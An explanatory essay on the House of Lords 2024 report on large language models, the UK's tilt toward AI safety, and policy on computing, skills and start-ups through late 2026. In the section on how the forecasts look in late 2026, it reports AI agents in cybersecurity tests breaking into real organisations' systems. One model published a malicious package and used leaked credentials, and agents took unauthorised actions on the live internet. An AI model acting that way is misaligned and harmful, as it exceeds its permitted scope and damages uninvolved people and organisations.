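# The House of Lords report on large language models (2024) and its case for a more opportunity-minded UK AI policy

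## The inquiry and the British AI policy it examined

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) is a British parliamentary report on the kind of artificial intelligence behind ChatGPT and what the UK government should do about it. The committee published it on 2 February 2024, fourteen months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and three months after the government hosted the first international summit on AI safety. Its members backed the government's general approach but complained that ministers had recently "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". They warned that the country would fall behind its competitors unless ministers gave more attention to commercial opportunity, academic research and more immediate harms.

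### A select committee and its powers

The House of Lords is the unelected upper chamber of Parliament. Its select committees are cross-party groups of members who take evidence and make recommendations. The committee behind this report covers the media, digital matters and the creative industries, which helps explain why a report on language models has a chapter on copyright. The thirteen-member committee criticised Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, though its chair, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, was also a Conservative.

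A select committee cannot change the law, spend public money or give orders to a department. The government has two months to respond to a committee's report, as Antoniou (2024) noted in *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report*, but ministers may reject any of the recommendations. Their response to this report is dated 17 April 2024, and the committee published it on 2 May. Stowell called the government's inaction "a de facto endorsement of tech firms' practices" in a letter quoted in the House of Lords' *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to large language model report*. Peers debated the report on 21 November 2024. The motion, recorded in the House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), was that the House "takes note" of the report, which did not commit anyone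 to act on it.

The committee relied on Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, for technical advice. He was also a research director at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, which gave evidence to the inquiry. He agreed with the institute not to disclose information about the inquiry and to stay out of work to influence policy on the inquiry's core topics until it ended. Some committee members also had interests to declare. Lord Kamall, for example, sat unpaid on the advisory board of the Startup Coalition, which lobbies for young technology companies and submitted evidence to the inquiry.

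### The inquiry

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee began its inquiry on 7 July 2023, according to Parliament's online record. In its call for evidence, the committee asked what had to happen over the next one to three years for Britain to respond to the opportunities and risks of language models. Its six main questions were how the models would develop, what the greatest opportunities and risks were, whether the government's policy dealt with them adequately, whether regulators had enough expertise and money, what other options existed, and how the British approach compared with those of the United States, the European Union and China. The finished report covers the three years to early 2027.

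The committee took evidence from 41 expert witnesses and reviewed over 900 pages of written submissions. It wrote to ten regulators about their readiness, met small businesses at the London offices of the software company Intuit, and visited Google and University College London. The hearings opened with Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who ran the government's AI taskforce, and closed with Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI.

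Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Stability AI all sent witnesses to the inquiry, and OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz submitted written evidence. Many publishers, authors' societies and music bodies did too, most of them to complain about the use of copyrighted work. Anthropic is missing from the witness list, although it was one of the three companies that Sunak had named in June 2023 as willing to give the government early access to their models. Many of these witnesses stood to gain or lose from the policies under discussion, and the committee acknowledged that some organisations might have an interest in exaggerating or downplaying risks.

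The committee called its subject a "Goldilocks problem", meaning that regulation can come too early or too late. It cited the British "Red Flag Act" of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of a motor vehicle waving a red flag, as an example of regulating too early. Its example of regulating too late was the seatbelt, which was invented in 1885 but did not become compulsory for British drivers until 1983.

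### What a large language model is

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns relationships between pieces of data and uses them to predict sequences, mainly sequences of words. Developers design the software and collect a very large body of text, often with automated programs that copy it from websites. They then train the model on this text, adjusting its internal numerical values (its parameters, or weights) to improve its predictions. They can also fit the model to a particular task by training it further on selected material, which is called fine-tuning.

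A system built this way can write, summarise, translate and produce code. But it bases its output on what is probable and plausible, which is partly why the models of the time so often "hallucinated", giving fluent answers that were wrong or invented. Its developers also cannot always trace how a given input led to a given output.

LLMs are a kind of foundation model, which developers train on large datasets and can adapt to many uses. The committee chose LLMs as a comparatively contained case study of generative AI, and gave less room to image and other generators. It avoided the term "open source", whose meaning people in the field dispute, and used "open access" for models whose developers publish more of the code, data or trained parameters, so that others can inspect and alter them. Developers of closed models keep most of this private.

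The committee expected the technology to move quickly over the three years it was considering. It cited a government estimate that the computing power used in training had grown 55-million-fold in a decade, and the research group Epoch told it that a state-of-the-art model could eventually cost between $600 million and $3 billion to develop. The committee compared the likely impact of LLMs to that of the internet.

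### The White Paper

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) set out the policy that the inquiry examined. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it in March 2023, ten months before the Lords' report, to explain how Britain would regulate AI. It was a White Paper, a document in which the British government states its policy, often ahead of legislation. DSIT was only a month old when it published the paper.

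DSIT proposed five principles. AI should be safe, secure and robust; appropriately transparent and explainable; and fair. Organisations should have clear accountability and governance for the systems they use. The last principle, contestability and redress, is that people should be able to challenge a harmful decision or outcome.

The principles had no statutory force. DSIT relied on Britain's existing regulators, some 90 of them, to apply the principles in their own fields, and created no new body to do so. The medicines regulator would cover AI in medical devices, for instance, and the Information Commissioner's Office would cover personal data. Teams of government officials, called "central functions", were to monitor risks across sectors and help regulators apply the principles consistently. The committee later found that the government had been slow to set up these teams.

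The government reasoned that early rules would do more harm than good. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Government white paper proposes five principles for AI development and use* (2023), picked out one line as the best summary: "rushed attempts to regulate AI too early would risk stifling innovation". The industry the government sought to protect employed more than 50,000 people and had contributed £3.7 billion to the economy in the previous year, according to government figures reported in Computing's *UK aims for 'agile' AI regulation*.

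DSIT expected to place a legal duty on regulators eventually to have due regard to the principles, but it was in no hurry. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, answered "No" when the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked whether to expect an AI bill in the parliamentary session that began in November 2023.

Business groups broadly welcomed the plan for its flexibility. Critics, including the National Union of Journalists, told the Lords committee that the plan gave regulators too much to do and delayed hard decisions.

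DSIT also left some subjects out of the White Paper, notably copyright, skills and compute (the chips, software and infrastructure that AI needs). The government was handling these separately. It had announced about £900 million for computing that same month, its 2021 National AI Strategy covered skills, and the Intellectual Property Office was trying to broker a voluntary code between AI developers and copyright holders. Even good regulation under the five principles would not train engineers or supply chips, and the committee examined all three subjects at length.

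### British AI policy during 2023

Alongside the White Paper, the government announced a taskforce on foundation models, and much of the committee's account of 2023 describes how this body changed. On 24 April, Sunak and Donelan gave it an initial £100 million. In the UK Government's announcement that day, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, they compared it to the taskforce that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. The new taskforce would report directly to the two of them and build "sovereign" capabilities so that British public services could benefit from the technology. The money was for infrastructure and public service procurement, and ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months.

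The committee used this announcement to represent policy before the turn to safety. That is fair for the spending plans, but safety was already prominent. Donelan said in the same press release that "the greatest capability we can develop is in the safety and reliability" of these systems, and that the taskforce would prioritise this.

On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. Eleven days later DSIT named Hogarth as chair of the taskforce. In the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth linked the role to the coming summit, while Sunak spoke of economic growth and public services as well as safety.

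DSIT announced on 7 July that it had disbanded the AI Council, a panel of outside experts set up in 2019. The council's role included promoting the growth of AI in Britain and its adoption by businesses.

On 7 September, the government renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, adopting the usual term for the most advanced general-purpose systems. In a written statement to Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers explained that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's "role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI". They also listed the seven members of its new advisory board. Three held national security posts, including the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and two were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. The others were a former head of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges and Sunak's representative for the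 summit. The statement still gave the taskforce the job of strengthening British AI capability and developing uses for the public sector.

The same month, the government disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body whose remit was to find ways to maximise the benefits of data and AI. The centre itself continued. The committee dated the board's closure to 9 September, although the notices it cited are from 12 and 26 September.

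At the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the government confirmed that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body for testing and research on advanced AI. Two parts of the taskforce's mission, boosting the use of AI in the public sector and strengthening national capabilities, would stay in DSIT as policy work. In seven months, an organisation set up to build and adopt AI, as well as make it safe, had become one that concentrated on safety.

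Before the inquiry finished, Stowell told the computer scientist Wendy Hall that the committee was "very conscious of an apparent shift" toward safety since the creation of the taskforce, according to a hearing transcript published by UK Parliament. The report's timeline supports her on the names of bodies, the choice of advisers and the public emphasis. It is weaker evidence of a shift in funding, because it includes only one sum, the £100 million in April. The committee concluded from the timeline that safety had become the government's primary focus.

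### The "goldrush" phrase

Much of the press coverage focused on the word "goldrush", which does not appear in the report. It comes from Stowell's statement to the press, which the lawyer Tom Whittaker reproduced in *Large language models and generative AI* for the firm Burges Salmon. She said that Britain should not miss opportunities out of caution over "far-off and improbable risks", and later added, "We must avoid the UK missing out on a potential AI goldrush." Between these remarks, she said that the country had to address risks to take advantage of the opportunities, which most headlines left out.

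The phrase "AI goldrush" probably reached newsrooms with the official release. MLex's *UK could miss 'AI goldrush'* (2024), which the news service labelled as an official statement, is time-stamped 00:01 on 2 February, the minute the report was published. Silicon UK's *Lords* and LBC's *UK should be more positive about AI* also used the word "goldrush" in their headlines. The committee used drier language in the report, writing of a "multi-billion pound race" to dominate the market and warning that Britain "must not lose out".

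### The main recommendations

The committee asked the government to rebalance its strategy toward opportunity and to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy. It also wanted safeguards against regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve a few companies instead of the public. It recommended more computing power, better skills, support for university spin-out companies, and a study of whether the state should acquire its own language model. It called for faster work against cyber attacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation, for indicators to warn of catastrophe, and for compulsory safety tests on the most powerful models. It said regulators should get stronger powers and quicker support from central government, the Law Commission should review who is liable when a model causes harm, and government and industry should develop accredited standards and audits.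 The committee advised against extensive legislation aimed solely at LLMs for the time being, and against copying American, European or Chinese rules. If talks on a voluntary code had not settled the copyright dispute by spring 2024, it said, ministers should prepare to resolve it themselves, by changing the law if necessary.

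## The argument that policy had tilted too far toward safety

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee did not want the government to stop working on AI safety. It praised the Bletchley summit and accepted that recent advances had called for rapid security checks. But it thought ministers were letting other work slip, and it reasoned in four steps:

1. During 2023 the government's attention and its institutions shifted toward high-stakes safety.
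2. Companies and universities working on AI got too little attention as a result.
3. Britain cannot lead on AI safety for long without them, because they train the experts, give them a reason to stay and earn the country a say in international standards.
4. The shift would therefore cost Britain influence over safety as well as wealth.

If the link between industry and safety holds, even a minister who cares only about safety has a reason to support companies and universities.

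### The witnesses

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, thought AI safety was important but told the committee that the government had "pivoted" into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". She said older priorities were slipping, notably skills, industry adoption and support for disrupted sectors. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit body, complained that big technology companies had largely shaped the summit's narrow view of risk.

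Moez Draief, managing director of the AI company Mozilla.ai, said that the skills people gain by working on commercial models are often the ones that safety work most needs. The Royal Academy of Engineering warned that Britain would probably lose influence over standards and regulation if it did not quickly become a centre for developing and using language models. The committee added that the government would struggle to hire specialists if the best took better offers abroad.

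Draief's evidence also supports some safety work, however. He worried about Britain not "building or testing models", and the government had just created the AI Safety Institute to test them. By April 2024 the institute had hired 30 technical experts, including leading figures from industry and academia, according to the government response (Donelan, 2024). Those hires fit Draief's account of where the skills come from, but they do not show that the employers who teach them have to be British.

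Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that the work remained balanced even though the public rhetoric had changed. The committee found some support for this, including university research funding, fellowships, a £400,000 competition on fairness in AI and a programme called BridgeAI that helps businesses adopt the technology. Ian Hogarth, who ran the taskforce, argued instead that safety should come first. He said national security had "a certain urgency" and the government should deal with it before it could "really start to think about the opportunities".

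Viscount Camrose, the minister, conceded that the "tone" had veered between innovation and risk, and hoped to give them equal emphasis in future. He said the government had closed its two advisory bodies to become more agile, not because it was losing interest in responsible innovation. His concession about tone addressed part of the committee's complaint. The committee asked ministers to "recalibrate" their rhetoric and attention, and to direct more funding to responsible innovation.

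The committee stretched its evidence in one place. It questioned the growing focus on making "AI systems safe" instead of encouraging innovation and adoption, and cited Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, among its sources. But in a passage the committee quoted later in the report, Russell complained that developers try to add safety to finished systems when they should design safe ones from the start. He wanted better safety work, so his complaint doesn't support shifting attention from safety to innovation and adoption.

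### Spending and regulation

Public spending offers only limited support for the claim that policy had tilted toward safety. The government announced £900 million for computing in March 2023 and another £500 million that November, and later put the year's total at £1.5 billion. It gave the Safety Institute £100 million for its first two financial years and about £400 million to the end of the decade. The committee said that about 87 per cent of the institute's £35.5 million budget for 2023–24 was capital spending, which left less than £5 million for salaries, administration and other running costs.

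The computing total overstates the money for AI because it includes a general scientific supercomputer. Lord Vallance, science minister in the Labour government elected in July 2024, later told the House of Lords that people should not confuse that kind of machine with AI computing. Without it, about £800 million remains for the national pool of AI computers, which is eight times the institute's two-year budget and twice its allocation for the decade. The comparison is rough, since the spending periods differ and safety researchers need computers too, but it is hard to adjust the figures enough to make safety the larger item.

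Stowell (2024) answered this in her letter to Donelan of 2 May 2024, dating the shift to between April 2023 and January 2024 and noting that ministers had conceived "a substantial proportion" of their growth schemes before it. That is true of the £900 million, but the government announced the further £500 million in the month of the Bletchley summit, midway through that period. The £500 million alone exceeds the institute's planned budget for the decade. The committee's case is stronger when it rests on ministers' time and public statements, which budgets do not measure.

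Britain also had no AI statute, and Tech Monitor reported that the committee's charge surprised industry observers because the government was known for its hands-off approach. Carolina Sanchez of the engineering firm Cambridge Consultants told the site that putting safety first does not stifle innovation. She argued that clear rules can speed it up, and that the procedures regulators attach to those rules are what slow innovators down.

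That is a reasonable reply to the claim that safety rules were holding British companies back, which is how Tech Monitor summarised the report. It is a weaker reply to the committee itself, which wanted compulsory safety tests for the most powerful models and complained mainly of neglect rather than excessive regulation.

### The forecasts behind the argument

The case for rebalancing also depends on how likely a catastrophe is, because a narrow focus on preventing one would make sense if it were probable within three years. To compare the dangers, the committee used a scale from the National Risk Register, the government's public list of the most serious threats to the country.

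| Risk level | Economic damage | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Millions of pounds | 1–8 | 1–17 |
| Limited | Tens of millions | 9–40 | 18–80 |
| Moderate | Hundreds of millions | 41–200 | 81–400 |
| Significant | Billions | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 |
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |

The committee expected that over the next three years language models would mainly make existing crimes easier and cheaper, with minor to moderate effects. It looked at cyber attacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation. Lyric Jain, who ran the counter-disinformation company Logically, estimated that Russia's Internet Research Agency had spent at least $10 million on its campaign around the 2016 US election, and that a private individual could now generate comparable material for $1,000.

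Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group said that models currently made cyber attackers more efficient and lowered the barriers to entry, but did not give attackers a transformative new capability. The committee warned that even moderate gains could be expensive for badly prepared organisations. The WannaCry attack of 2017 affected 30 per cent of NHS trusts and cost £92 million, which would count as "limited" economic damage on the committee's scale.

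The committee judged catastrophes "not likely within three years", but would not rule them out. It thought a model might help someone make and release a biological or chemical agent, although the attacker would still need expertise, materials and probably sophisticated facilities. It also thought AI agents might carry out advanced cyber attacks and improve themselves during them, or a model built into the power grid or a military planning system might suddenly fail and engineers might struggle to find out why.

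The committee gave two slightly different definitions of a catastrophe. In the summary it specified more than 1,000 British deaths "and" tens of billions in damage, but in the chapter on risk it wrote "and/or". A cyber attack that caused £20 billion in damage and killed nobody would meet only the second definition.

The committee treated existential risk separately. In its basic scenario, people would gradually build extremely capable AI into important systems and then lose control of it. The committee thought this would almost certainly not happen within three years and was highly likely not to happen within ten, which left a "remote chance".

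Russell told the committee that the systems of the time lacked "the ability to construct and execute long-term plans", which they would seem to need in order to overcome human resistance. But he could not say with any certainty that fixing such shortcomings would take researchers more than 20 years. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the language model company Cohere, did not see a strong existential risk from these models. The committee had decent grounds for its three-year forecast, but its confidence about a whole decade was greater than Russell's evidence supported.

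### How the forecasts look in late 2026

The committee's three-year forecast period ends in February 2027. Its forecasts of what models would be able to do are now fairly easy to check, but its estimates of the probability of disaster are much harder to judge.

In early 2024 the committee noted that models struggled with multi-step tasks but thought some improvement within three years highly likely. It was right, and progress has been fast. The research group METR measures this progress by timing human experts on a set of tasks and then testing AI agents on the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a human needs. The agent's "time horizon" is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

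*I underestimated AI capabilities again* discusses forecasts for 2026 that a METR researcher made in January of that year. At the time, the longest time horizon METR had measured on software tasks was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Within weeks, the researcher thought the forecasts were much too conservative.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can keep working. The best evidence of how long agents can keep working comes from an assessment Anthropic published in September 2026 of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

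Claude Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. It needed an email address, which required a phone number, so it tried payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one. When that failed, it used a free email service to open an account on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It then published three versions of a malicious package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

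This is close to a future danger the committee described, in which agents would move around the internet semi-autonomously, carry out sophisticated exploits and use payment systems. It said research suggested that such capabilities did not yet exist. They now largely do, although Mythos 5 failed to pay for anything and did not improve itself.

The incidents also make Russell's observation less reassuring, since a model can now pursue a goal for many hours through repeated setbacks. They do not show a model planning to overcome human resistance. Anthropic found that each model worked alone, stuck to the exercise and did not try to hide its actions. The tests also ran without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's released products. But Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. In a recreation of the Mythos 5 case,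 Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

The British government's own testers had a similar accident. The Safety Institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times in July 2026. AISI (2026) found that in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to a passage from the institute's technical paper that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in his blog post *Incident Report* (2026).

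Attackers have used these abilities too. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anley's description of models as an aid to efficiency was fair when he gave it, but it does not cover attacks run mostly by AI.

The committee's broader forecast, that models would mostly help people commit familiar crimes, has held up better. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance and fraud. It also covers biological misuse, which the committee had placed among the catastrophic risks. One company's case studies show what people attempt, but they can't establish whether total harm has stayed "minor to moderate".

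The committee expected open access models to multiply but thought they were unlikely to overtake the best closed models within three years. That forecast has held so far, although by late 2026 the best open models were only months behind. Such a short lag leaves little time to prepare before a dangerous new capability reaches open models. As Google DeepMind told the committee, users can get around the safeguards on an open model, and its developer cannot withdraw it after release.

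None of these incidents came close to causing 1,000 deaths. That is consistent with the committee's forecast about catastrophe, but it is only weak evidence that the forecast was sound. Suppose one forecaster put the chance of a catastrophe within three years at 1 per cent and another put it at 10 per cent. Three years without a catastrophe would be 99 per cent likely if the first was right and 90 per cent likely if the second was. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right would now give the second about a 48 per cent chance of being right, down from 50.

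The committee was relaxed about the gravest risks partly because models could not yet do certain things. Models can now do some of those things, which is better evidence about the risks than the absence of disaster. This weakens the committee's case for giving high-stakes safety a smaller share of ministers' attention, but strengthens its case for testing models. It does not weaken the claim that good safety work needs people who have built models.

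### The government's answer

The government at first rejected the report. "We do not accept this," a DSIT spokesperson said on the day of publication, in a Press Association story carried by LBC. The spokesperson said the government was already spending millions of pounds on AI for healthcare, education and business growth. The spokesperson also said that "the future of AI is safe AI" and that Britain had spent more than any other government on safety research.

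The formal response of 17 April was much friendlier. Donelan welcomed the committee's support for the government's overall approach and called getting the balance right "a key priority". She did not say whether ministers had got it wrong in 2023, but pointed to more than £3.5 billion of investment in AI since 2014, of which the Safety Institute's £100 million was less than 3 per cent. Because that total covers ten years, it is poor evidence about a change that the committee had dated to a few months.

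The committee had asked the government to publish a register of AI dangers, both immediate and catastrophic, and the government's response described a new DSIT team that was developing one. The government neither endorsed nor disputed the committee's forecasts for the next three and ten years.

On 2 May, Stowell replied that the two sides had more in common than the first media comment had suggested. She welcomed the government's work on start-ups, computing and safety tests, but repeated the charge that its focus had moved too far toward safety. Her sharpest comparison was that safety had received about £400 million and the prime minister's attention, while copyright had received a failed series of roundtables. This contrast is better evidence of uneven attention than the computing budget, because ministers accepted that both problems needed solving.

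Donelan (2024) replied on 16 May, thanking the committee for recognising the government's "strategic focus on ensuring a balanced approach", although Stowell had not done so. Donelan also wrote that the government had introduced many of its initiatives "over the past year", which did not settle the argument about timing. Two that she had cited in April, a forum of business leaders and a £7.4 million fund for AI training, were announced in early 2024. They may show ministers changing course, but they are weak evidence of how balanced policy was in 2023.

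### The Lords debate of November 2024

Labour was in power by the time the House of Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, and Stowell used the debate to press the new government. She told peers that the greatest danger was failing to seize AI's opportunities. She said the French government had spent €7.2 billion on AI since 2018, 60 per cent more than Britain's, and criticised Labour for cancelling the planned supercomputer in Edinburgh.

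Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, attacked the committee's treatment of existential risk. He said that the report gave the subject seven of its 259 paragraphs and that a three-year forecast offered little comfort about the longer term. He compared precautions against disaster to fire insurance, which people buy even though their houses will probably not burn down. This is a serious objection, because a small chance of an irreversible loss can matter more than a likely but limited harm. The committee accepted that the government had a duty to monitor existential risks but insisted that they must not distract it from opportunities and more immediate dangers. To defend that position fully, it would have needed to show that preparing for existential risks came at the expense of dealing with immediate ones.

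Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer who joined the committee after it finished the report, agreed that the government needed a more positive vision. He also thought that AI could pose an extinction risk and that even distant catastrophes needed a regulatory response.

Lord Griffiths of Burry Port, who had taken part in the inquiry, told peers that he had disagreed at the start with Michael Wooldridge, the committee's specialist adviser. Wooldridge had urged members to keep their focus on the positive side of the technology, but Griffiths was worried about its implications. He spoke about Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the wartime atomic bomb project once he learned that Germany had stopped trying to build a bomb. On this account, the committee's optimism partly predated its review of the evidence.

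Camrose, now in opposition, called the report excellent, although it had directed much of its criticism at his own department. Vallance, replying for the government, did not say whether his predecessors had struck the right balance. He called AI an opportunity that ministers wanted to seize and said a plan for doing so would follow very soon. He also promised binding requirements for the handful of companies developing the most advanced models.

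Vallance noted that leading scientists disagreed about existential risk. Yann LeCun of Meta had dismissed the fears as "preposterously ridiculous", Geoffrey Hinton wanted people to confront the danger now, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was looking for a middle way. Vallance said that the government's risk team would have to consider, in the long term, whether AI systems might develop a capacity for "autonomous harm".

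## Computing power, skills, companies and a British model

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee argued that Britain could not lead on AI safety without companies and universities. These would need computers, trained people and money, and the committee made proposals on all three. It also asked whether the state should have its own language model.

Rishi Sunak, Labour's Keir Starmer and, since July 2026, Andy Burnham have each dealt with these proposals as prime minister. Burnham's government announced it would abolish DSIT and divide its work among the Cabinet Office, an enlarged business department and the culture department, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026).

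### Computing power

British universities have a strong record in AI research, but the committee heard that the cost of computing was making work on LLMs unaffordable for them. The £900 million of March 2023 was for an "exascale" supercomputer, which can do at least a billion billion calculations a second, and the AI Research Resource, a national pool of AI computers. Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind thought this money, with the £500 million that followed in November, provided the right "ingredients". The committee pointed out that Microsoft alone planned to spend £2.5 billion on British data centres over three years.

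The committee concluded that the government would struggle to afford computing power on the scale needed to keep up. It asked ministers to give companies more incentives to invest in computing in Britain, structured to save energy. It also wanted researchers and small firms to have access to high-end computers on fair terms. Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at Glasgow, had called for a "national resource" for academic work on LLMs. Jeremy Silver of the innovation agency Digital Catapult thought that opening public computing facilities to small firms would get the most out of limited money.

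Private data centres add to the computing power located in Britain, but they do not automatically solve the problem of access, because universities still have to pay to use them.

In the government's response, Donelan (2024) said that £300 million had gone into the AI Research Resource, for the Isambard-AI machine in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. She cited Microsoft's £2.5 billion investment and Google's $1 billion data centre in Hertfordshire as examples of partnership with industry. She did not offer new incentives or explain how small firms would get time on the public machines.

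The Edinburgh supercomputer has had the most troubled history of these projects. Labour cancelled it in 2024, then announced in June 2025 that Edinburgh would host a national supercomputer after all, with £750 million of public money. EPCC (2026), the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, reported that the search for a supplier began at the end of July 2026. It expected to name the supplier in early 2027 and start the service in the first quarter of 2028. Builders had completed the building's frame by September 2026, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026).

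The new machine will have up to 24 megawatts of power, about 14 times what Edinburgh Airport uses. EPCC expects it to resemble the large European systems built around GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, but will not know the full details until it chooses a supplier. So it is not yet clear whether Britain will get the exascale computer the Conservatives promised.

The delay has also left a gap between national supercomputers. EPCC said that ARCHER2, the existing one, would close in November 2026, more than a year before its replacement arrives. Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, wrote that the public research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) had "inexplicably" made this decision. His one consolation was that the slow progress had given researchers time to adapt their software to GPUs.

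The AI Research Resource has done better. In January 2025 Labour published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a list of 50 actions that included expanding public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. The UK government's progress report a year later, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), recorded that Isambard-AI had opened in July 2025 and that ministers had set aside up to £250 million for cloud computing. They also planned to increase the Cambridge supercomputer's capacity sixfold by spring 2026. By its own count, the government had met 38 of the 50 actions, but most of the time allowed for the twentyfold expansion remained.

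The expansion's budget is unclear. Starmer's foreword to the progress report put it at £2 billion. Highways Magazine, reporting on the 2025 spending review, gave the same figure for the whole action plan, including scholarships and a fund to help public bodies adopt AI. If both figures describe the same money, less than £2 billion will go on computers.

Labour also did what the committee had asked on private investment. It designated five "AI Growth Zones", where data centre developers get help with planning permission and power supplies. Developers in Scotland and north-east England also get energy discounts. By January 2026 the government credited the zones with £28.2 billion of investment, more than 11 times the Microsoft sum that had impressed the committee. Much of this investment was still only promised, since the government said its next task was to move the zones "from designation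 to delivery". The largest commitment in Tech.eu's *UK government announces billions of pounds of AI investment* (2025) was £10 billion from Vantage Data Centers for a campus in South Wales.

Small firms can now get free time on the public machines, but demand far exceeds supply. The UK Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU hours, equivalent to about 7,600 chips running continuously for a year. The fund responded by doubling the computing time available to the start-ups it supports. But by June 2026 it had given computing time to only six companies, according to *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*. Whether access meets the committee's "fair terms" now depends heavily on how officials choose among applicants.

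### Skills and doctoral places

The committee found no plausible evidence that AI would soon cause widespread unemployment, but expected some workers to lose out. It asked the government to work with industry to expand retraining and to focus support on the people most exposed to disruption. It also wanted more secondments into government from companies, universities and civil society. Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, had recommended both secondments and better pay for technical civil servants. The committee attached conditions to these secondments because staff on loan from AI companies could make regulatory capture more likely.

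Donelan replied that the government had put £290 million into AI skills and talent since 2018. She also described a planned framework for what different groups, from citizens to AI professionals, should know about AI. She did not take up the proposal for more secondments.

Labour has worked on a much larger scale. By January 2026 the UK government and its industry partners had delivered more than a million free AI courses, and the government aimed to train 10 million workers by 2030. The first figure is for courses rather than people, and it does not show whether the workers most at risk took them. In October 2026 ministers promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This research could help ministers direct retraining to the people the committee had in mind.

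The committee's most specific worry about skills came from a visit to UCL Business, which commercialises research at University College London. The committee's hosts said that changes to the funding of Centres for Doctoral Training, which recruit and teach PhD students in groups, had significantly reduced the number of funded AI places. David Barber, who directed UCL's AI centre, called the situation "alarming" and said that centres with a record of producing successful companies were at significant risk.

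The committee feared that universities would seek the missing money abroad, including from China. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had recently warned that funders could demand intellectual property in return. The Lords therefore asked for a review of how UKRI distributed its AI doctoral funding.

The government partly conceded the point. Donelan announced 12 new centres that would recruit students every year for five years, but admitted that public money would pay for fewer students in total. She blamed inflation and higher student stipends. UKRI was looking for private sponsors, and she hoped they would keep the overall number of PhDs steady.

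Stowell accepted that recruitment was rising in some areas, but thought the government had not answered the committee's question. The committee had asked whether the method of allocation was leaving a gap at a few leading universities, which foreign funders might then fill, and a national total could not settle that. She noted that the deputy prime minister had warned in a speech on 18 April, the day after the government's response, that foreign funders could exploit universities that depended on them. She asked whether the government's review of academic security had looked at UKRI's allocations.

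Labour's main new scholarships fund study below doctoral level. The Spärck scholarships pay for master's degrees at nine universities, and the TechGrad scheme was to start with up to 350 undergraduates and grow to 900 a year. These schemes may increase the number of people qualified to begin a doctorate.

### Spin-outs and start-ups

Nathan Benaich, founder of the AI investment firm Air Street Capital, told the committee that Britain had long struggled to support spin-outs, which are companies that academics set up to commercialise their research, and to persuade businesses to stay. Silver was less worried about where a company expanded. He suggested trying to keep its ownership in Britain even if it grew in the United States.

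The committee proposed more accelerator schemes, starting with ones for businesses useful to the public. These schemes give young companies training, contacts and sometimes money. The committee also wanted universities to offer founders better licensing and ownership terms. A university often owns the rights to its researchers' inventions and takes a share of companies built on them, and a large share can leave founders and investors with too little. Finally, the committee asked for funding at every stage of a company's growth.

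Donelan agreed with most of this. An independent review had made similar proposals in November 2023, while the inquiry was under way. The government had accepted them all, and it asked universities to compare their terms with the review's recommended practice and report back by the end of 2024. Officials were also mapping existing accelerators to find gaps.

Some later support was small. Lewis Silkin's *Autumn Budget 2025* (2025) described a £4 million scheme to help up to 100 researchers start companies or take secondments in industry, or £40,000 each if all the places are filled.

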